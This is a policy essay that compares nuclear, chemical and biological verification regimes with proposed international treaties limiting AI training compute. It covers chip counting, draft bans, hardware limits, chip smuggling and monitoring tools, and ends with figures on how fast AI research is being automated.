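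In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found from their samples that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and the board reported this to the Security Council the following year. An agreement with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

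Iran has stayed in the treaty but keeps inspectors out of the places that matter most. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, but a second war broke out in February 2026.

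Before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At that level the stock contained

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities,

or enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. The detection goal for such material is one month. By November 2026 the agency had not verified the stock for about seventeen months, and its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

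The board took almost fifteen months to report its finding to the Security Council. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western governments say the board deferred the report at successive meetings to give Iran time to cooperate. On 9 September 2026, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

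Iran objects that two nuclear-armed states bombed sites under international safeguards. The bombing doesn't excuse Iran from inspection, but it makes it harder to win support for cooperation. A government whose inspected plants have been bombed will fear that the next inspection report will help someone choose targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger between nuclear rivals, and data centres are also easy to find and bomb.

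The dispute also prevented agreement at the NPT's review conference in May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran refused to accept it. The five nuclear-armed members had also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. In the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a senior UN official stressed that the treaty's obligations remain in force, but warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other members will keep their commitments if the nuclear powers neglect their own.

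### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires all 193 members to give up chemical weapons and gives none of them special status. The United States and Russia had the largest stocks in the world and had to destroy them under inspection. When the United States finished in 2023, all declared stocks had been destroyed.

The convention also covers private industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and mustard gas. A company that makes, processes or uses more than a tonne of it a year at one plant must declare this, and above ten tonnes the plant is subject to inspection. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that the plant's output matches its declaration and that it is not making banned chemicals. Under managed access, the company can cover equipment or hide papers that would reveal trade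 secrets, but it must then answer the inspectors' questions some other way.

American chemical companies helped work out these procedures and lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. They wanted to protect their reputation, and they stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because members restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-members.

Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory when routine visits cannot settle its suspicions. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the accused state cannot refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote to stop it. However, the accused state can keep inspectors outside the disputed area for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, long enough to move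 a good deal of evidence.

No government had used this power by the mid-2020s, more than 25 years after the convention took effect. Accusing another state is risky because the inspectors may find nothing, the accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and the accused may retaliate with a challenge of its own. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not invoke such inspections against a violator backed by a great power.

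Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated the attacks and suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention in 2021, but Russia, Syria's ally, protected it in the UN Security Council.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. Its members ban the weapons in national law and, since 1987, have agreed to send each other annual reports on matters such as research centres, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks. When Wasil and colleagues wrote, the convention's support unit had a staff of three.

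The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Its Biopreparat organisation employed more than 50,000 people, produced anthrax and smallpox in bulk, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, judging the inspections both too weak and too intrusive. Its ambassador said that a cheater could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and American officials feared that inspectors would expose honest companies' secrets.

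Both complaints had some basis, because accounting for material hardly works in biology. One gram of bacteria that doubles every hour becomes about a kilogram in ten hours, given enough nutrients. A laboratory can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and grow it again from a single vial once they leave. Inspectors have no significant quantity to look for, and the same fermenters that make vaccines could grow anthrax.

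Wasil and colleagues conclude from such cases that an AI agreement needs strong verification. The contrast between the chemical and biological treaties supports this conclusion, although the Soviet leadership might have cheated under inspection too. The cases also show how much inspectors depend on informers. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear sites in 2002, just as defectors exposed Biopreparat. An AI treaty should therefore protect employees who report a secret training run, and this protection would cost far less than an inspectorate.

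### What an IAEA for AI would count

The obvious substitute for uranium is the advanced chip. Counting chips should be easier than accounting for plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because each one is a separate object that can carry a serial number, like a fuel assembly. Inspectors could also work out a significant quantity. Suppose the treaty's limit is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To finish a forbidden run in 90 days (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds), a cheater would need

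10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With a year to spare, about 8,000 chips would be enough. Inspectors who counted chips every three months could hope to notice the loss of 32,000 before the training run ended, and an annual count might be enough to catch the loss of 8,000. Like any compute threshold, though, these figures would have to be lowered regularly as training methods improved. The IAEA, by contrast, has used much the same detection goals since its advisers proposed them in 1977.

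A more basic difficulty is that an AI company can cheat without diverting anything. A country that makes bombs from reactor fuel has to take the fuel out of the reactor, but a company can run a forbidden training job on declared chips, in a declared data centre, with every seal intact. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that an inspector would have to ask whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. A uranium enrichment plant poses a similar problem, since its operator can enrich further than declared, but inspectors can check for this by testing dust from the plant. Inspectors at a data centre would need some record of what the chips had computed, and engineers are still working out how to provide one.

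Once training is over, an agency could do about as little about copied weights as the biological convention can about a hidden vial, because copying does not deplete the original. Most of the writers in Hatz's review who discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, above all that software is diffuse and changes quickly. This objection holds for finished models but is much weaker for training, where inspectors can still count chips.

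Hiring the inspectors would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Higher pay could solve this problem. A thousand inspectors at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, which is little compared with what companies spend on data centres, though governments may be unwilling to pay it. Inspectors would also need new procedures every six to 24 months as AI changed, whereas procedures under the chemical convention have stayed largely the same since 1997.

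### Whom it would inspect, and what it could offer

The NPT is a poor guide to who should accept inspection, because it puts the lightest checks on the five countries with the most dangerous technology. An AI agency built that way would search for chips in Brazil and Kenya while the United States and China opened only the data centres they chose. The chemical weapons convention is a much better model because it applies the same rules to every member. Andersson Sundén and colleagues likewise want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, rather than giving the IAEA more work. They looked at 99 verification provisions in 33 treaties and found that agreements between two countries nearly always use the parties' own inspectors, while agreements among many countries use an international body about half the time. If Washington and Beijing signed first, they might well begin by inspecting each other.

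Countries without frontier AI would want something in return, as countries without nuclear weapons did in the NPT. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. Shared technology can be diverted to weapons, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Access to a model that runs on a member's servers would be safer to share, since the supplier can cut it off. But the recipients will see that as a drawback, and a treaty that left them permanently dependent would cause the same resentment as the NPT.

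Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose a way around states' reluctance to accuse each other. A monitoring network would watch electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly would trigger an inspection without any state having to request one. This is a good idea if the trigger can distinguish a secret training run from an ordinary rise in activity, because companies would quickly lose patience with false alarms. But it would help only with detection. In Iran, the agency's own staff raised the alarm, and governments then spent over a year deciding whether to pass the case on.

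An AI body that reported violators to the Security Council would do even worse, because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. Negotiators could instead have penalties take effect unless members vote to stop them, just as the OPCW's challenge inspections go ahead unless members vote to stop them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had such a provision, which no veto could block. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reports that UN sanctions returned 30 days after Britain, France and Germany invoked it in August 2025. In response, Iran said it would suspend its new agreement with the IAEA's inspectors.

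## Proposed treaties to limit large AI training runs

Most draft treaties on AI limit training, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that inspectors can visit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on training any system with more than an agreed amount of compute, and left the enforcement agency to later negotiations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a less strict limit, which developers could exceed after audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of AI safety institutes could pause work that looked too risky. Later drafts give much more detail on who would count the chips and what would happen to violators.

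### A ban led by Washington and Beijing

The strictest detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

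- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run before it starts and let officials examine the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of a model that already exists, the limit is 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are far below the amount of computation companies already use for training. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 60 times the computation allowed by the main limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They point out that the Washington naval treaty of 1922 also set limits that forced the great powers to scrap existing ships. The AI draft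 is less strict in one respect, since companies could keep running the models they had already trained.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so few individuals would come near the limit. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity data, police work and intelligence, and would track new ones from the factory.

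The chip limit is meant to make an illegal run hopelessly slow outside monitored sites. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the main limit. But they could reach the lower limit for further training in six months. Since reinforcement learning on an existing model can add a lot of capability, that part of the draft needs a smaller chip limit or some other check.

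Scher and colleagues would also have governments forbid research that makes general-purpose models more capable. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year, so a cap on compute alone would soon stop working. Governments would look for violations through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which makes the ban easier to enforce. But an idea for a better algorithm can fit on a page, so policing research would be much more intrusive than counting chips, especially in countries where researchers expect to publish what they find.

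An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would run it from day to day. The head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is much faster than the Montreal Protocol process, in which even an uncontested change takes about a year.

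The council is a weaker part of the design. It approves challenge inspections, and its decisions require consensus. As that article reads, China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The chemical weapons rule would be much safer, because it lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden project by other means. Some governments would fear that this permitted attacks on data centres whose locations they had just declared, and Iran's experience has made that fear more reasonable. Article VII of a related draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow lighter monitoring of sensitive sites, such as the data centres of armies and intelligence agencies. That might persuade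 more governments to sign, but it would put the weakest checks where a government is most likely to hide a forbidden project.

### Hardware limits and compute budgets

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could not run forbidden jobs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes changing the hardware to prevent them. Chips could have a built-in limit on how much computation they perform, or stop working unless the owner renewed a licence. Manufacturers could also fix which other chips each chip can connect to, which would make it hard to combine small clusters into a large one.

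A global registry would record each chip from manufacture to use, and sellers would have to check their customers' identities, as banks do. Governments could restrict exports and set production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to taxation. Hardware limits work like tax withheld from wages, because both apply before anyone can break the rule. Audits of chip supplies and computing records correspond to tax audits, and officials could fine data centres or seize illicit chips when they found a violation. They look to the IAEA and the OPCW as models for the inspecting institutions.

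They do not settle on one threshold, but mention two figures common in regulatory proposals: 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. These do not fit together well. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations a second would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. A treaty that relied on the cluster limit alone would permit training far beyond the other figure.

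Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that several of the hardware methods are not ready. Chips already in data centres lack these features, and replacing them would take years. Rivals would also have to trust the new design. *If you can't trust, then verify* notes that in decades of talks, Washington and Moscow never agreed on a computer chip for arms inspections, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it.

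*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how companies divide their computing power, rather than the size of any one training run. Each company would record the chip type, chip-hours and purpose of every job, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a company that uses 66 per cent of its compute to make models more capable cuts that share to 20 per cent, and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. Reallocating compute would affect a company's revenue less than shutting down its data centres. The limit would also cover reinforcement learning and experiments by AI systems, which a limit on single runs can miss.

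Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. They think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company with a million chips could still misreport the work of 60,000. An error of that size is tolerable if the aim is to slow the industry down, but too large for enforcing a ban.

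### Daley's warning agreement

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines a less restrictive agreement, under which the United States and China could keep training models of any size but would have to tell each other first. He calls this a demanding test case and does not present it as a finished treaty.

Suppose the agreed threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and an American company plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶. The company would have to declare the run before starting and accept monitoring. American law would also require the company, cloud providers and other owners of large clusters to log what their chips do in records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Chinese companies would have the same duties under Chinese law.

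A secretariat that both governments control then receives reports based on the records and compares them with the inventory of chips. The comparison resembles the accounts that inspectors check under nuclear safeguards, with chip-hours in place of kilograms. A site with 50,000 chips has

50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours

to account for every 90 days. If the records explain 100 million and repairs and idle time explain another 3 million, then 5 million are missing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those hours are enough for 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only 7 per cent of Daley's threshold in this example, so the secretariat might just ask the company to explain. Under MIRI's draft, the same gap could conceal seven illegal runs.

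If the explanation were poor, the secretariat could request an inspection under managed access. The two governments would have agreed beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley suggests more intensive inspection or a suspension of access to each other's markets. Agreeing on the consequences early would help avoid the delay that followed the IAEA's finding against Iran, although either government could still refuse to carry them out.

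Reports must also arrive early enough to reveal a secret training run before it finishes. If the secretariat collected reports every 90 days and took another 30 to analyse them, it might not discover a secret 100-day run until day 120, when the model was finished and someone could already have copied it. With monthly reports and ten days of analysis, the first gap would appear by about day 40. This is why Daley wants continuous records and a rapid procedure for challenges.

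Uppsala University (2026) makes a case for a neutral secretariat if more countries join. Two governments can inspect each other, but hundreds of pairwise inspections would be very hard to coordinate. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. Each state would probably still do some monitoring of its own, for example of power use and chip shipments. In Uppsala's treaty data, all ten clauses that protect such monitoring from interference come from agreements between two countries, so drafters of a wider treaty would have little precedent to copy.

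Daley's agreement works only if both governments want warning more than they want to surprise each other. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) looks to game theory for a basis for cooperation between them, and its sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), moves on to a model for governing frontier AI. Whether restraint is rational depends on what a successful cheater would gain. Suppose each side values mutual restraint at 3 and an open race at 1. A cheater who succeeds gets 5, and one whom monitors catch in time ends up in an open race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

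*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 < 3,

which means that *p* must be above 50 per cent. If success brought a lasting monopoly worth 20, *p* would have to be about 90 per cent. Daley accepts that a leader who expected such a monopoly would have no reason to join.

Doubts about whether the other side would show restraint also matter. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether America would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. Good monitoring could resolve that doubt, but it could not give a government a reason to want restraint.

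### How many chips a run needs

An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days, or about 29,000 for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290 chips for 100 days.

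Newer chips lower these numbers. Each processor in Nvidia's GB200 systems has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the same precision. At the same 40 per cent of peak, it would perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, two and a half times as many as the H100. The table uses an assumed power draw of about 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 and about 2 kilowatts for a GB200 processor, each including its share of the server and cooling.

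| Training run over 100 days | H100 chips | Power | GB200 processors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 11,600 | 23 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 1,160 | 2.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 116 | 0.23 megawatts |

Many developers now do part of their training at 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles the speed and would halve the number of chips again.

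A site that draws 20 to 40 megawatts needs a large electricity connection and a lot of cooling equipment, so intelligence agencies have a good chance of finding it. The 116 Nvidia GB200 processors needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP fit in two racks of 72. They use about as much power as a supermarket, and nobody could identify them in a satellite photograph. Enforcing MIRI's lower limit therefore depends on knowing where nearly every advanced chip is, while a limit of 10²⁶ can be enforced even if some chips are unaccounted for.

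Even a training run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to identify inside a much bigger site. Companies are building data centres that draw a gigawatt, and the run's 40 megawatts would be only 4 per cent of that. Outside observers might know where the building is and how much electricity it uses, but they would need records from inside to tell whether a particular run is taking place.

### What monitors can and can't see

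Chip factories are the easiest things to monitor. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors at a few plants could record most new chips before they are shipped. China has not let Taiwan join treaties as a state, but Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could accept chip inspections in the same way. China also makes AI chips, so its factories would need inspectors too.

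Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need land, power lines and cooling, and take months to build. Monitors can watch the construction by satellite and compare the finished building's electricity use with the amount its owner declared.

The purpose of a computation is much harder to observe. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Training a model usually produces a different pattern of power use and network traffic from running one for customers, but the difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time producing answers that the developer then scores. A model can also gain abilities without new training if it uses more computation on each question. Daley concludes that training compute is a useful warning sign for now but won't always be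 one.

A company might also divide a training run among several sites, firms or countries. Each owner's records could then look harmless, and the secretariat would have to work out that they described a single run. Better algorithms are even harder for monitors to detect, because they may change only how capable the finished model is. Counting chips also does not show how many copies of a finished model exist.

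Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI arms control with nuclear treaties. The neutron detectors that distinguished Soviet missiles took a physical measurement that any trained expert could check, but no comparable instrument can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Research on how models work internally has not produced evidence that experts would all accept. Compute can be measured fairly objectively, but measuring it reveals only the size of a training run, and of two runs of equal size, one may produce a harmless model of protein structures and the other a dangerous general agent.

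### Chips that nobody has counted

A secretariat can compare records with an inventory only if the inventory is roughly right. If a country has five million chips as fast as the H100, even an inventory accurate to within 1 per cent could omit 50,000 of them, more than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs.

Chip smuggling shows how quickly such a gap can open. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If gathered together, 140,000 chips as fast as an H100 could complete almost five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The range is wide because smugglers leave few reliable records, and that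 uncertainty would be a problem for a treaty even if the true number were low.

Court cases give firmer evidence of chip smuggling, though on a smaller scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They had falsified shipping papers to hide the contents and destination. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips. That is well short of the number needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but about 18 times the number needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

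Scher and colleagues argue that this problem will not shrink as factories make more chips, because it depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Factories will soon have made far more new chips than the world has now. But if 140,000 are missing today, they will remain enough for the same training runs until they wear out, however many chips inspectors register next year.

A treaty could reduce the incentive to smuggle chips. Chinese buyers now pay smugglers because they cannot buy the best chips legally. If China joined and its companies could buy chips for monitored data centres, most would probably prefer the legal route, and Chinese customs officers would have a reason to help. An amnesty for people who declared smuggled chips would make the first inventory more complete, since owners who expect punishment will keep them hidden. Article VI of the draft treaty on the website for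 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions a ban on making any new AI chips if smuggling proves impossible to stop. Such a ban would also keep new chips from hospitals and laboratories that would use them safely.

### How ready the tools are

In 2024 *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* reviewed ten methods for finding illegal training runs or data centres. It sorted them into those that need no help from the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules for hardware. Governments could use much of the first group now, since they already have satellites and intelligence agencies. Inspections and interviews could begin once the parties agreed to them, but the hardware methods need years of further work.

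*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could check many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, and that with serious effort, rules for AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years. Governments would install simple devices in data centres to record what the chips do, and build a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where computers could examine confidential records and release only the result. Some other AI activities would be harder to check.

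One method for checking records is to repeat part of the work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms describes inspectors re-running a fraction of the logged activity on hardware that both sides trust. They might take a saved copy of a model from the middle of training, feed it the data that the log lists next, and see whether they get the next saved copy. Small numerical differences are normal, so the test must allow for some. If a company had falsified one segment in 20 and the inspectors re-ran 60 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be

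0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or 5 per cent. This is an efficient check on the log, but it cannot reveal a chip that the log leaves out, which is why the inventory matters so much.

Scher and colleagues write that methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and that owners could probably defeat them if inspectors didn't know where the chips were. Their draft treaty therefore starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and moves towards automatic checks later.

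*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments need not wait for new technology, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the leading AI companies. Auditors who could read internal plans, question staff and look at the computing schedule would have a good chance of noticing a large secret project, because hundreds of people would have to work on it. American companies have already agreed to let outside evaluators in, but those evaluators are American nonprofits that the companies chose. An auditor answering to Beijing would alarm Washington far more. Auditors might also miss a military project unconnected to the known companies.

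### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that progress on one part of verification can make another part worse. He starts from Coe and Vaynman's point that inspections can expose weaknesses as well as violations. Detailed records of a data centre would show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A country that fears exposure will restrict the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less certain that the country is complying. The rival then demands more access, which makes the first country more afraid of exposure.

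Better analysis can speed up the cycle. Suppose a company reports only the total number of chips in use each week. If the total falls from 40,000 to 5,000, an analyst may guess that a large run has ended and that a new model is coming. The analyst could learn much more by combining these figures with satellite pictures, job advertisements and purchasing records. A rival can also store the data and study it later with stronger AI systems. A cautious government will therefore judge the risk by what future analysts might learn, and may refuse to allow reports that would be harmless today.

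Domestic opponents can also use doubts about verification to resist a treaty. Daley draws on the scholar Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows how opponents of a test ban used real technical doubts to argue against it. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of success as a reason to reject the ban. Seismologists could not settle how much risk was acceptable, because that was a political choice. An AI treaty would face similar demands to rule out every hidden cluster, and each new requirement would mean more intrusive inspections.

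The main answer to Daley is that an inspector rarely needs the raw data. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as the ability to attest to particular claims, such as the properties of a training run. The inspector may need to know only whether a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. A jointly inspected data centre could process the full records and release only a yes or a no. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the underlying information, could in principle do something similar without a shared data centre. The CargoScan X-rays at Votkinsk followed the same principle of checking a claim without full disclosure.

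Daley accepts much of this answer. He wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and that the inspected country can check what was collected and kept. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks. But nobody has shown that this filtering would work across a whole treaty against a state's intelligence service. Repeated answers also reveal more than a single "no", which reveals very little. If a daily answer changes from "no" to "yes" on 14 March, it shows when the run crossed the threshold. Filtering the treaty's data also can't limit what a government learns from its spies and satellites.

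Privacy-preserving checks seem likely to weaken Daley's cycle considerably for a simple rule with a high threshold, because inspectors need to ask only a few questions and can tolerate small errors. They would help much less with MIRI's proposed ban on research, because inspectors would need to understand what people are working on. Daley's argument is therefore strongest against the most ambitious treaties.

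Daley proposes that the two countries begin testing before they negotiate. Government agencies, AI companies, chipmakers and independent scientists would try out monitoring systems, measure what they detect and what they leak, and publish the conclusions without explaining how to evade the checks. Nuclear seismologists did something similar in the Group of Scientific Experts, whose methods later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Their work took two decades, and Daley wants much shorter rounds for AI. These could start as parallel national tests or unofficial exercises while the governments are still deciding whether they want a treaty.

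## How the cases compare on speed and on who has to agree

Governments and funders took anywhere from ten weeks to 27 years to turn a credible warning into a first binding rule.

| Case | First credible warning | First binding rule | Time between | Who had to agree | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Italy | Reports from Wuhan, December 2019 | National lockdown, March 2020 | 70 days | One government, then millions of people | Infections, hospital admissions, deaths |
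| Gain-of-function research | Ferret experiments, 2011 | American funding pause, 2014 | 3 years | One government as funder | Expected harm or spread of the virus |
| Recombinant DNA | Objections to Berg's experiment, 1971 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 5 years | One main funder and the laboratories it paid | Containment of each experiment |
| Nuclear tests | Fallout from a Pacific test, 1954 | Partial test ban, 1963 | 9 years | Three nuclear states | Explosions |
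| Ozone | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | First Montreal limits, 1989 | 15 years | Eleven countries to start, later all | Tonnes made and traded |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Acheson-Lilienthal report, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 24 years | Now 191 states | Kilograms of nuclear material |
| Long-range missiles | Hiroshima, 1945 | SALT I, 1972 | 27 years | Two states | Launchers |
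| Frontier AI | One-sentence statement on extinction, 2023 | No limit on training by December 2026 | Over 3 years so far | Two leading states, a few companies, open-weight developers | Chips, training compute, test results |

Some of these dates are debatable. Four countries restricted CFCs in spray cans within about five years of Molina and Rowland's warning, and computer scientists had published worries about losing control of machines long before 2023. But moving a date by a few years would not change the pattern that single governments and funders acted within five years, while treaties that limited something took at least nine.

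Visible harm sped up international agreement on CFCs. Governments set no international limits in the eleven years before British scientists reported ozone losses over Antarctica, but they signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after that report.

### How fast AI is moving

Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises the company's report. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to hand over.

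A share can't go on doubling, but the odds of success can keep rising. They went from 0.30 (23 successes to 77 failures) to 0.85, a factor of about 2.85 in seven months. At that rate, a year later they would be

0.85 × 2.85^(12/7) ≈ 5.1,

which means a success rate of 84 per cent. If the growth were half as fast, the rate would still reach 68 per cent. Two data points make a weak forecast, but a year is the time the ozone treaty's parties need for even an uncontested change.

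Anthropic's figures rose even faster. The Rundown AI reports that the company's model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings itself, which makes the figure less reliable.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a smaller but still large effect. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. If all AI progress sped up that much, 57 months of progress at the old pace would fit into the 30 months between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. But the report discloses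 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so others can't check the judgement.

Slow disclosure is itself a problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Italy took ten weeks to go from the first report out of Wuhan to a national lockdown in early 2020.

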